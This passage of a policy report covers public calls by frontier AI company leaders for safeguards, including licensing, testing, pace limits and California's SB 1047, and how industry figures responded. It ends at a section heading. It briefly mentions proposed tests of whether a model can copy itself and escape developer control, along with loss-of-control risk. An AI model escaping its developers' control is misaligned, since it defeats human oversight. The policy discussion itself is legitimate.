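# Calls for AI safeguards by the heads of frontier AI companies, and how other industry leaders responded

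## Who makes these calls and what they ask for

Frontier AI companies train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Since 2023 the people who run these companies have repeatedly asked in public for limits on their own technology. At first they asked for licences and safety disclosures. By late 2026 they were also asking for a legally required waiting period before one AI model may help build a much stronger one. Other leaders in the industry have joined some of these calls and ignored or attacked others. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the latest round, on 30 November 2026, when leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind spoke out within hours of each other.

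A call for safeguards is a public statement in which a company's leader asks for rules, outside checks or restraint that would apply to AI developers, including the leader's own company. This excludes requests only for limits on foreign rivals, which are requests for trade policy.

### The leaders and what they sell

Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The models are closed, meaning that customers pay to use them but the company keeps control of the trained parameters. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, puts revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. The net loss was $80.7 billion, including a non-cash accounting charge of $72.4 billion. Anthropic's incentives are clearer from its future bills. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its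 S-1*, a line-by-line review of the share-sale filing, counts roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. To meet them, the company needs its sales to keep growing. A rule that delayed only Anthropic's models would hurt it badly, more than a rule that delayed every company's models would.

Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Greg Brockman is its president. OpenAI also makes most of its money by selling access to closed models. In *AI*, a newsletter post on Anthropic's filing, Parekh (2026) expects OpenAI to go public in 2027.

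Demis Hassabis, Koray Kavukcuoglu and Sundar Pichai speak for Google. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reports that in August 2026 Hassabis became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent, Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu took over the daily running of the lab as senior vice president and reports to Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet. Of the three, Hassabis talks most about limits on AI, but he no longer manages the lab day to day, so his endorsement of a proposal commits Google to less than Pichai's would. Google can also fund AI from search advertising and cloud computing, so it could survive a delay more easily than Anthropic or OpenAI.

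Elon Musk is chief executive of SpaceX, whose xAI business makes the Grok models. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026. Satya Nadella is chief executive of Microsoft, and Mustafa Suleyman heads its AI division. Microsoft builds its own models, but it also rents out computing power, sells software that runs on other companies' models and has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI.

Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising. Meta released several generations of its Llama models with open weights, meaning that anyone could download, run and modify the trained parameters. Clément Delangue is chief executive of Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open-weight models. A rule that made open release difficult would take away much of what Hugging Face hosts.

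Jensen Huang is chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use for training. Nvidia profits whichever AI company is ahead, and a slowdown in training could cut its orders. Marc Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which backs AI startups. A testing requirement that costs every developer the same amount would be hardest on small companies like those in its portfolio.

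A dispute in July 2026 exposed several of these interests. The Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled the best American ones, and some people in Washington wanted restrictions. Huang and Nadella signed a letter defending open systems, according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). Amodei denied ever having sought a ban, but he asked for mandatory safety testing of both open and closed models. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also wanted export controls on chips. Those controls would reduce Nvidia's sales.

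Each of these positions fits the speaker's business, since free downloads compete with Anthropic's paid product but help sell Nvidia's chips. Business interest alone is a poor guide to a company's position, though, because OpenAI also sells closed models and it joined the campaign against curbs on open ones. Amodei's stated reason is that developers struggle to put guardrails on downloadable models or to monitor their use, which is a factual claim whose truth doesn't depend on who benefits.

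### The safeguards, from lightest to heaviest

The lightest safeguard proposed is a transparency law, which makes developers publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents but gives no one the power to stop a model. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore began by supporting transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, to produce the evidence for better rules later. Amodei now considers these laws insufficient because he believes the risks have arrived.

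Amodei's proposal would also require a qualified third party to examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The examiner would look for four dangers: help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could do the work, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects. Musk, by contrast, has suggested that the leading companies test each other's models before release, according to the Chinese financial news service 财联社's *AI安全之争愈演愈烈，黄仁勋：无需任何新法律* (2026). Rivals would have the skill and a motive to find faults, but also a motive to exaggerate them.

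Embedded evaluators are a more intrusive kind of outside check. They are safety assessors from another organisation who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. They can see how a finished model behaves in tests, as other outside testers do, but also how the company trained it and whether staff follow their own safety rules.

Testing alone cannot stop a release, so the third safeguard gives the government power to block or reverse one when the results are bad enough. Amodei compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration, the American agency that certifies aircraft. He would limit the power to the same four dangers and add protections against political favouritism. Licensing is stricter, because the developer needs official permission before training or releasing a model above some threshold. Under a blocking power, the model goes ahead unless an official objects. Reversal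 works much better on closed models, because a company can switch off its own service but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

Limits on pace go further than rules about releases, because they cover a company's internal work. Pacing means deliberately slowing the rate at which AI capabilities improve, without stopping development. The main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the next round of research. The early stages are already visible. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025. A rule about releases would not prevent this, since a company can use an unreleased model for its own research.

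There are two proposed designs for a pace limit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes speed limits as one of five principles for legislation. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model to help build its successor. Altman and Brockman would instead limit how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limit as developers prove that their safeguards work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they do not say what the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Because these details are missing, the OpenAI proposal is currently harder to evaluate than Amodei's and harder for a company to violate.

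The strictest safeguard is a pause, in which developers stop training more capable models for some period. Amodei rejects it as infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first, and he believes that careful developers can make the technology safe. VandeHei and Allen also call his 60-to-90-day wait a "pause", but it would suspend only one use of a new model while other work continued.

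This ordering assumes that somebody enforces each measure. A voluntary commitment is a public promise without legal force, so a voluntary pause may restrain a company less than a disclosure law with fines.

### Why ask for rules and keep racing?

A small example from game theory shows why the leaders of these companies might not stop racing even if they think the race is dangerous. Critics often treat this combination as hypocrisy, arguing that the leaders could simply stop. Suppose two companies each choose to slow down or to race. The numbers below are invented and stand for everything a company cares about, including profit and avoiding disaster. Company A's result comes first in each cell.

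| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they slowed. This is a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts its safety effort because it expects the others to do the same. Promises do not help, because they don't change the payoffs in the table.

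Now add a law that fines any company 2 points for racing.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

With the law in place, if B slows, A scores 3 by slowing and 2 by racing. If B races, A scores 0 by slowing and −1 by racing. Both companies therefore slow, and each scores 2 points more than it would without the law. A company in this position can sensibly race today while lobbying for a law that would stop it from racing.

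In the first table, a company always gets 1 point more by racing than by slowing, so the expected fine must exceed 1 point to deter racing. If inspectors catch a racing company with probability *q* and the fine is *F*, the condition is *q* × *F* > 1. A fine of 2 works only if inspectors catch more than half of the violations. This is one reason embedded evaluators matter so much to Amodei's plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls them the key step for verifying any commitment on pace.

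Anthropic's behaviour fits the first table fairly well. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the company will admit embedded evaluators but will not otherwise slow down on its own, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate AI research. The six-week delay that VandeHei and Allen note in the start of training for Anthropic's next model fits less well. Either a short delay hurts the company less than the table suggests, or its leaders will sometimes accept a loss. The table also leaves out Amodei's hope that one company's good practices will lead the others to adopt them.

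The example also leaves out that there are more than two AI companies, and that a fine in one country doesn't affect a company in another. Anthropic has concluded that a meaningful slowdown would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to agree. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, likens this to arms control. The table also assumes that both companies prefer slowing together to racing together. Someone who sees little danger in AI would swap the 3s and the 1s. Both companies would then do better by racing together, and the law would only make them worse off.

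The same table also describes price fixing, with "charge high prices" in place of "slow" and customers paying for the 3s. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals for this reason, so Amodei wants a waiver from it, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). The arithmetic shows why a company would ask for a binding rule, but not whether the public would gain from one.

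### How other leaders respond

Replies to these calls fall into five types. The most substantial is a matching commitment, in which a rival promises to do the same. When Amodei pledged in September 2026 to let embedded evaluators into Anthropic, Altman said OpenAI would match him.

On 30 November Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, and said he looked forward to working with governments on it. His endorsement did not commit Google to any specific step.

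Some leaders share the goal of safety but reject the proposed remedy. Jensen Huang told an audience in September that "we don't need any new laws" (Stanciuc, 2026). He said instead that a company should not release a product if it lacks confidence in the product's safety. His position addresses the argument for testing but not the argument about pace, which concerns what companies do with models before release.

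Others reject the danger itself. Huang has done so too, putting the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, according to *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026). Weeks earlier, he had said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control.

In the last type of response, critics attack the motives of those calling for safeguards. *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Huang has suggested the alarm over AI-driven cyberattacks is also a sales pitch. David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means that rules come to serve the firms they regulate, often by keeping out competitors. Sacks argues that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but the makers of small custom models cannot.

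A company can answer that charge with a costly signal, which is a statement backed by an action that would be costly for someone who did not mean it. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". The pause would qualify if the cost was as large as the company implies.

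## 2023: the pause letter, Altman's licensing proposal and the extinction statement

### The pause letter

The first prominent call to slow down came mostly from people outside the frontier AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The letter called for a public, verifiable pause that included all the main developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols for independent experts to audit. The letter also called for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power and legal liability for harm that AI causes.

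To support their demand, the signatories cited OpenAI's own statement that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit how fast they increased the computing power behind new models. The signatories said that point had arrived.

Kahn (2023) reported the pause letter's first signatories in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, and the total later passed 31,000. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign.

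Musk had just founded an AI company when he signed the letter. He registered X.AI in Nevada on 9 March, according to a filing described in Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*. He launched it publicly as xAI in July. In *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023), Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the rival developer Inflection AI, said he looked "a little bit askance" at someone who signed a call for a pause while speeding up his own work. At the 2026 trial of Musk's dispute with OpenAI, a lawyer asked why he had not disclosed the new company when he signed. Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter", according to Techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over*.

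A six-month pause would hardly have slowed Musk down. His AI company had barely hired its first researchers and could not have trained a model stronger than GPT-4 in that time, and the pause would have held back the competitors it needed to catch. His signature is therefore weak evidence that he meant what the letter said, though this has no bearing on whether the letter was right.

Altman, who had much more to lose from a pause, gave a mixed reply at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April. Business Insider reported that he agreed with parts of the letter but said it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The criticism was fair, because "more powerful than GPT-4" gives a lab no way to tell in advance whether a planned training run would break the rule.

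Altman also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5. In May he told the Senate that the company had no plans to start within six months, as The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) noted. OpenAI may therefore have come close to observing the pause without agreeing to it. Google kept building its Gemini model, Anthropic launched Claude 2 in July, and no government imposed a moratorium.

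### Altman's licensing proposal

On 16 May Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He gave the clearest version of his plan when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Altman wanted a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also wanted safety standards that included tests a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape its developer's control. Independent experts would audit whether the model met the standards.

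In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) was softer. He suggested "licensing or registration requirements" above a "crucial threshold of capabilities", but gave no figure for the threshold. Registration could mean only that a developer tells the government what it is doing. When Senator Mazie Hirono asked how such a scheme could work, he said he wanted licensing for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It was not meant for what models could do in 2023, so OpenAI's products at the time would not have needed a licence.

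The senators liked the idea. Lindsey Graham compared the proposed agency to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, since nobody can simply decide to build a nuclear plant. The law firm Pillsbury counted Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker as supporters of an agency too. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, told reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs", according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*.

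Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, disagreed at the hearing. She asked Congress for "precision regulation", which would govern particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. The strictest rules would apply to the uses that put people at most risk. Companies would have to assess the impact of those uses, including by testing for bias, and tell people when they were dealing with a machine. She thought existing regulators could do most of this, and that waiting for a new agency could delay action on harms that were already happening. When Graham pressed her, she said she did not think a new agency was needed, but she allowed that some tools might need a licence.

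Her approach has the advantage of not putting a hospital and a joke-writing app under the same rules just because they run on the same model. But Hirono noted that the same tool can write a joke or help commit election fraud, so a regulator cannot always sort the uses beforehand. Senator Chris Coons added that existing regulators lacked money and legal powers. Rules about use also cannot address a danger that arises before anyone uses the product, such as the self-copying in Altman's example. Montgomery had the better argument for ordinary harms like a biased hiring tool, but a regulator would have to examine the model itself to address the dangers Altman described.

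Congress did not create the agency.

### The extinction statement

Two weeks later, on 30 May, many of the leaders who had not signed the pause letter signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words. The statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed. So did Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran Inflection AI, Emad Mostaque of the image-model company Stability AI, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. The academic signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research.

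In *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, Meyer (2023) noted that neither Musk nor anyone from Meta had signed. CIO Dive found nobody from Amazon or Hugging Face among the more than 300 names. Meta and Hugging Face may have stayed away because of their stake in open-weight models. Musk's absence is harder to explain this way, since he had signed the more demanding letter in March and two people who became xAI co-founders are on the list.

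Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told journalists that a longer statement might bury its main message and draw objections to small details. Meyer thought the brevity suited the executives, because the sentence made their technology sound powerful without committing them to any action that could limit their choices. The linguist Emily Bender objected that the statement drew attention away from harm that companies were already doing.

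Meyer was right that the sentence committed nobody to anything. It asks for no rule or inspection, so by itself it isn't a call for safeguards. But by signing it, the heads of three leading labs publicly acknowledged that the technology they were building might kill everyone. That made it harder for them to dismiss the concern later and gave critics a stronger basis for asking why they kept building.

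### Andreessen, LeCun and Ng

Marc Andreessen (2023) replied within a week in the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He described AI as a technology that people own and control, and compared the idea that it would decide to murder humanity to a film plot. He then used a theory from the economics of regulation to explain who was spreading the fear, drawing a parallel with Prohibition. As Fortune (2023) explained, devout Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they believed it was ruining the country, while bootleggers wanted the ban because it would make them rich.

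In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely worry about AI, and the bootleggers are executives who would profit from rules that keep out competitors. "The Baptists are naive ideologues, the Bootleggers are cynical operators," he wrote, in a passage quoted by SiliconANGLE (2023). He expected the bootleggers to win and end up with a cartel.

Altman had already answered part of this at the Senate. He testified that he owned no shares in OpenAI, and GeekWire (2023) reported that he wanted oversight to concentrate on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own. That threshold would have exempted most startups, but not a startup or open-weight project that grew good enough to compete with OpenAI, and those are the competitors a bootlegger would most want to stop. OpenAI's investors also had money at stake, even if Altman held no shares. Microsoft alone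 had put in some $13 billion, by Metz and McBride's account. Still, Andreessen conceded in the essay that attacking people's motives was not enough and that their arguments deserved an answer on the merits.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, disputed the argument on the day of the extinction statement. He wrote on Twitter that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist. Until someone had a basic design for AI as capable as a dog, he thought, it was too early to discuss how to make it safe. In October he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying to capture the regulation of the industry, and warned that a small number of companies would control AI if they succeeded. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of this, and that governments should start discussing very powerful AI before it arrived. LeCun's objection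 about timing weakens as AI improves, unlike his warning that a few companies would control the technology.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and later invested in AI startups, thought AI was more likely to save humanity from a pandemic or an asteroid than to destroy it. In October he told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source models. He thought that licensing and the fear of extinction were both bad ideas, and that together they would crush innovation. Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger. His case shows that some of the alarm was independent of corporate interest, though the companies may still have made use of it.

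### Amodei's case for mandatory tests

On 25 July Amodei gave the same Senate subcommittee a more specific account of the danger. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, argued that Congress should make policy for the AI of two or three years later, because progress was fast and fairly predictable. He estimated a model's power by multiplying three quantities. The number of chips used in training was growing 2 to 5 times a year, the speed of each chip was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of the algorithms was roughly doubling every year. Together, these rates give growth of about 6 to 20 times a year. This was also, in effect, an answer to LeCun, since if a regulator waits for a dangerous model before starting work, models may be several hundred times more powerful by the time the rules are ready.

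Amodei's main worry was biology. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply the steps in making a biological weapon that need specialist knowledge not found in textbooks. They found that existing models could supply some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would supply all of them within two to three years unless developers added protections. Anthropic gave the committee only a coarse summary of the work, so outsiders could not check it. In May 2025, within the period he had named, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help with such weapons. That partly supports the forecast, although Anthropic made this assessment itself too.

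Amodei asked for tight security around chips and trained models, more money for the science of testing, and compulsory tests. Developers would have to test models at regular points during training and before release, and could not sell a model that failed. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement agency, oversee the process. He accepted that strict standards might substantially slow AI development and said this "may be a necessary outcome".

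He later said that Anthropic began with transparency laws because nobody yet knew enough to write detailed rules. That explanation fits poorly with what he told the Senate in 2023. He warned that year that the science of testing was in its infancy, but he asked for mandatory pass-or-fail tests anyway. His testimony was closer to his 2026 proposals than to the disclosure laws he supported in between.

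### The White House commitments

The government first responded with voluntary commitments from AI companies. Four days before Amodei testified, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting trained parameters from theft and reporting publicly on safety. Eight more companies joined in September and Apple in July 2024. The commitments were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues. The White House used voluntary commitments again in its accord of September 2026.

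Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether the 16 companies had kept their commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

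The average score was 53%. The table sets some of the scores beside the extinction statement.

| Company | Score | Senior signatory of the extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Altman |
| Anthropic | 80% | Amodei |
| Google | 77% | Hassabis |
| Microsoft | 73% | Scott |
| Amazon | 67% | none |
| Meta | 67% | none |
| Inflection | 37% | Suleyman |
| Stability AI | 37% | Mostaque |

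The companies whose leaders called most strongly for rules scored highest, but signing the statement predicts little by itself. Amazon and Meta scored far above Inflection and Stability AI, even though only the latter two companies' leaders had signed. Company size predicts scores better, perhaps because large companies have more staff to write safety documents. Inflection had also lost most of its employees to Microsoft in early 2024.

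Companies scored worst on protecting trained parameters from theft, with an average of 17% and eleven companies at zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the company scores it describes average 17%.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every kind of risk listed in the commitments, and only those two had formal agreements to share non-public information with the government. The highest average, 92% for watermarking and tracing AI-generated media, is misleading because half the companies made no audio or image models and got the points automatically.

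A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because the score means only that the researchers found no public proof. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, and only one of the commitments required them to publish anything. A high score does not show that a company changed its behaviour, because Wang and colleagues could not tell whether it was already doing what it promised. Their strongest finding is that the commitments were often worded too vaguely to test and that the White House set up no way to check compliance. As a result, outsiders still could not say two years later what the companies had done.

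President Biden went further on 30 October 2023 with an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to tell the government about their training runs and share their safety test results. The order was binding, but it gave officials no power to stop a release, so it fell well short of what Altman and Amodei had asked for. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Nobody cancelled the voluntary commitments, which had no legal force.

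### What OpenAI asked for in Europe, and Altman's change of position

In 2022, the year before Altman asked the Senate for licences, OpenAI lobbied European officials to weaken the EU's draft AI Act. Billy Perrigo reported this in *Time* in June 2023, based on documents released by the European Commission. The Act would place strict duties on "high-risk" systems, including human oversight and record-keeping. OpenAI argued that a general-purpose model like GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, even though customers might put it to high-risk uses. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default, and gave their developers a shorter list of duties instead.

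Altman had also said in May that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He withdrew the threat within days.

OpenAI said that European policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the law's aims. Its argument was respectable, and much the same as Montgomery's case for regulating uses. But Altman was telling the Senate that the most powerful models themselves needed regulation. The two positions can be reconciled, since he wanted licences only for future systems, while the European duties would have applied to products already on sale. Conveniently for OpenAI, neither position would have burdened what it was selling at the time, and this is better evidence for Andreessen's suspicion than anything Altman said in public.

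By 2025 Altman had dropped his licensing proposal as well. On 8 May he testified to the Senate again, this time beside Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the heads of the chip designer AMD and the computing company CoreWeave. Fortune (2025) called his testimony "worlds away" from his appearance two years earlier. He told senators that America needed to keep doing what had worked and "not make a silly mistake". When Senator Ted Cruz asked about a heavy-handed, European-style system in which the government approves AI in advance, Altman said such a system would be "disastrous".

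Cruz's question was loaded. A person could oppose the system he described and still want licences for a few extremely capable models, but Altman did not make that distinction. In 2023 he had said that the need for licences would grow as AI approached human-level ability. By May 2025 OpenAI's models were far more capable than GPT-4, so on his earlier reasoning the case for a licensing agency had become stronger.

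## 2024 and 2025: two California bills

In February 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener turned the previous year's general requests into a specific bill, SB 1047, which would have required the developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophes. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill also by Wiener.

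### What SB 1047 required

The bill covered any model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. President Biden's executive order had set the same computing threshold. That much computing gets cheaper as chips improve, so without the cost condition the bill would gradually have covered smaller companies.

According to a later summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill would have required a developer, before training began, to have a written safety protocol, defences against cyberattack and a way to shut the whole system down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An outside auditor would have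 checked compliance, and a new state Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance and updated the definition of a covered model. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer meant to train a covered model.

Most of the argument was about liability. The final bill required developers to take "reasonable care", the usual test for negligence, to prevent critical harm. A court would have considered the quality of a developer's safety protocol when deciding whether it had met that test. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. These penalties applied only once a model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, and only to models that developers directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin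 Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could still ask a court to order a developer to comply before anything had gone wrong.

SB 1047 was therefore much stricter than a transparency law. But it was weaker than the licensing Altman had proposed in 2023, because developers would not have needed permission.

### What Anthropic asked for and got

Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly on 23 July that it did not support the bill as written. It objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to sue a company over inadequate precautions when no harm had occurred. Anthropic argued that best practice in AI safety was still a matter for research. Its own leaders had spent months drafting a safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic argued that a new state agency that had never built a frontier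 model could easily require the wrong things.

Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Each large developer would design and publish its own safety protocol. The state would act only if a company failed to publish or follow its protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that no court would blame a laptop's maker for an attack that a terrorist planned on it, because the maker cannot prevent that. But an AI developer can train its model to refuse, so Anthropic thought the developer had a duty to try.

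Liability is a poor deterrent for the largest harms because a company cannot pay more than it owns. A company worth $20 billion that causes $200 billion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it, so fear of liability gives it at most a tenth of the incentive it should have to be careful. This is a reason for some enforcement before harm occurs, especially for the catastrophes that Anthropic says worry it most.

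The letter also marks a change from Amodei's request to the Senate a year earlier for compulsory tests. Anthropic's trouble applying its own policy is a plausible reason for the change. That trouble also lends some support to his later account of why the company started with transparency laws.

On 15 August an Assembly committee amended the bill in response to Anthropic and others, according to *AI Safety Newsletter #40* from the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill. The amendments removed the threat of prosecution for perjury over safety statements, most penalties for violations that had caused no harm, and the Frontier Model Division, a proposed agency that would have issued safety guidance. Anthropic had asked for all of these changes, as had other critics.

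Several of Anthropic's requests failed. The bill still required cloud companies to check their customers, gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and protected a wide range of whistleblowers. Some of the abolished agency's powers passed to another state body, which could set binding rules for auditors.

On 21 August Amodei wrote to Newsom on behalf of Anthropic (2024). He placed the amended bill about halfway between the original and the version his company wanted. He believed that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said Anthropic was not certain. The company had promised its support only if the legislature made every change it requested, and it never formally endorsed the bill. The letter offered Newsom little encouragement to sign. Amodei also wrote that detailed rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, once best practices were better established.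 He did ask for mandatory testing in 2026, which suggests that his objection about timing was sincere.

### Musk in favour, most of the industry against

Musk supported the bill more clearly. On 26 August he wrote on X that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass it, and that he had favoured regulating AI for more than 20 years. His support is better evidence of sincerity than his signature on the pause letter, because by 2024 xAI was building one of the world's largest computing clusters and the bill would soon have applied to its models. But it would also have applied to OpenAI's models, so his position did not put him at a disadvantage against his main rival.

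OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener opposing the bill on the same day that Amodei wrote to Newsom. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models. He wrote that federal agencies have the expertise on biological and nuclear weapons, and that states would compete with them for scarce staff. He also warned that engineers would leave the state and cited opposition from Nancy Pelosi and other California members of Congress.

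The point about expertise is a good one and is consistent with Altman's 2023 testimony, which proposed a federal agency. But Kwon did not identify any duty in the bill that OpenAI would struggle to meet. The federal bills he endorsed instead would have backed a government testing institute, provided computing power for researchers and paid for AI education. As he described them, none placed a safety duty on OpenAI, and Congress passed none of them that year. Amodei agreed that federal rules would be better in theory but did not expect Congress to act in time. Judging by 2024, Amodei was right about Congress, and OpenAI was in effect choosing no binding rule.

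Google told legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to Local News Matters. Meta gave a similar warning, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Neither Hassabis nor Pichai joined Musk in backing the bill, although Hassabis had signed the extinction statement the year before.

Meta objected in more detail. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote that the bill would create "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Anthropic had also argued that standards were immature, but it concluded that the law should rely on liability. Meta objected to liability too, complaining of "disproportionate obligations on model developers", who might be held liable for what other people did with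 their technology, according to Government Technology.

Liability was a bigger threat to Meta than to Anthropic, because Meta could not cut off someone who abused a model it had given away. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, replied that a company that chose to impose such a severe risk on the public should be ready to take responsibility. His argument is persuasive for dangers that a developer could find by testing before release, but weaker for those that appear only after other people have modified the model.

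Andreessen Horowitz (2024) sent Wiener the most detailed criticism of the bill on 2 August, before the amendments. The firm, which had invested in nearly 100 AI developers, argued that the $100 million threshold would not protect startups, because some had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. But the threshold applied to the cost of a single model, and a startup can raise that much without spending it all on one model.

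The firm had a stronger argument about fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a new purpose. The bill covered a fine-tuned model if the extra training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, whatever it cost. The firm noted that the computing power used to train AI models was growing about fourfold a year, so more companies would reach that threshold. The August amendments addressed this by exempting any fine-tuning that cost less than $10 million.

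Andreessen Horowitz also thought the bill unconstitutional. It argued that the bill burdened trade between states and did not require any link to California, but also that developers could escape it by leaving the state. These claims are hard to reconcile, because moving to Texas would not help a developer if the law also applied there.

### The veto

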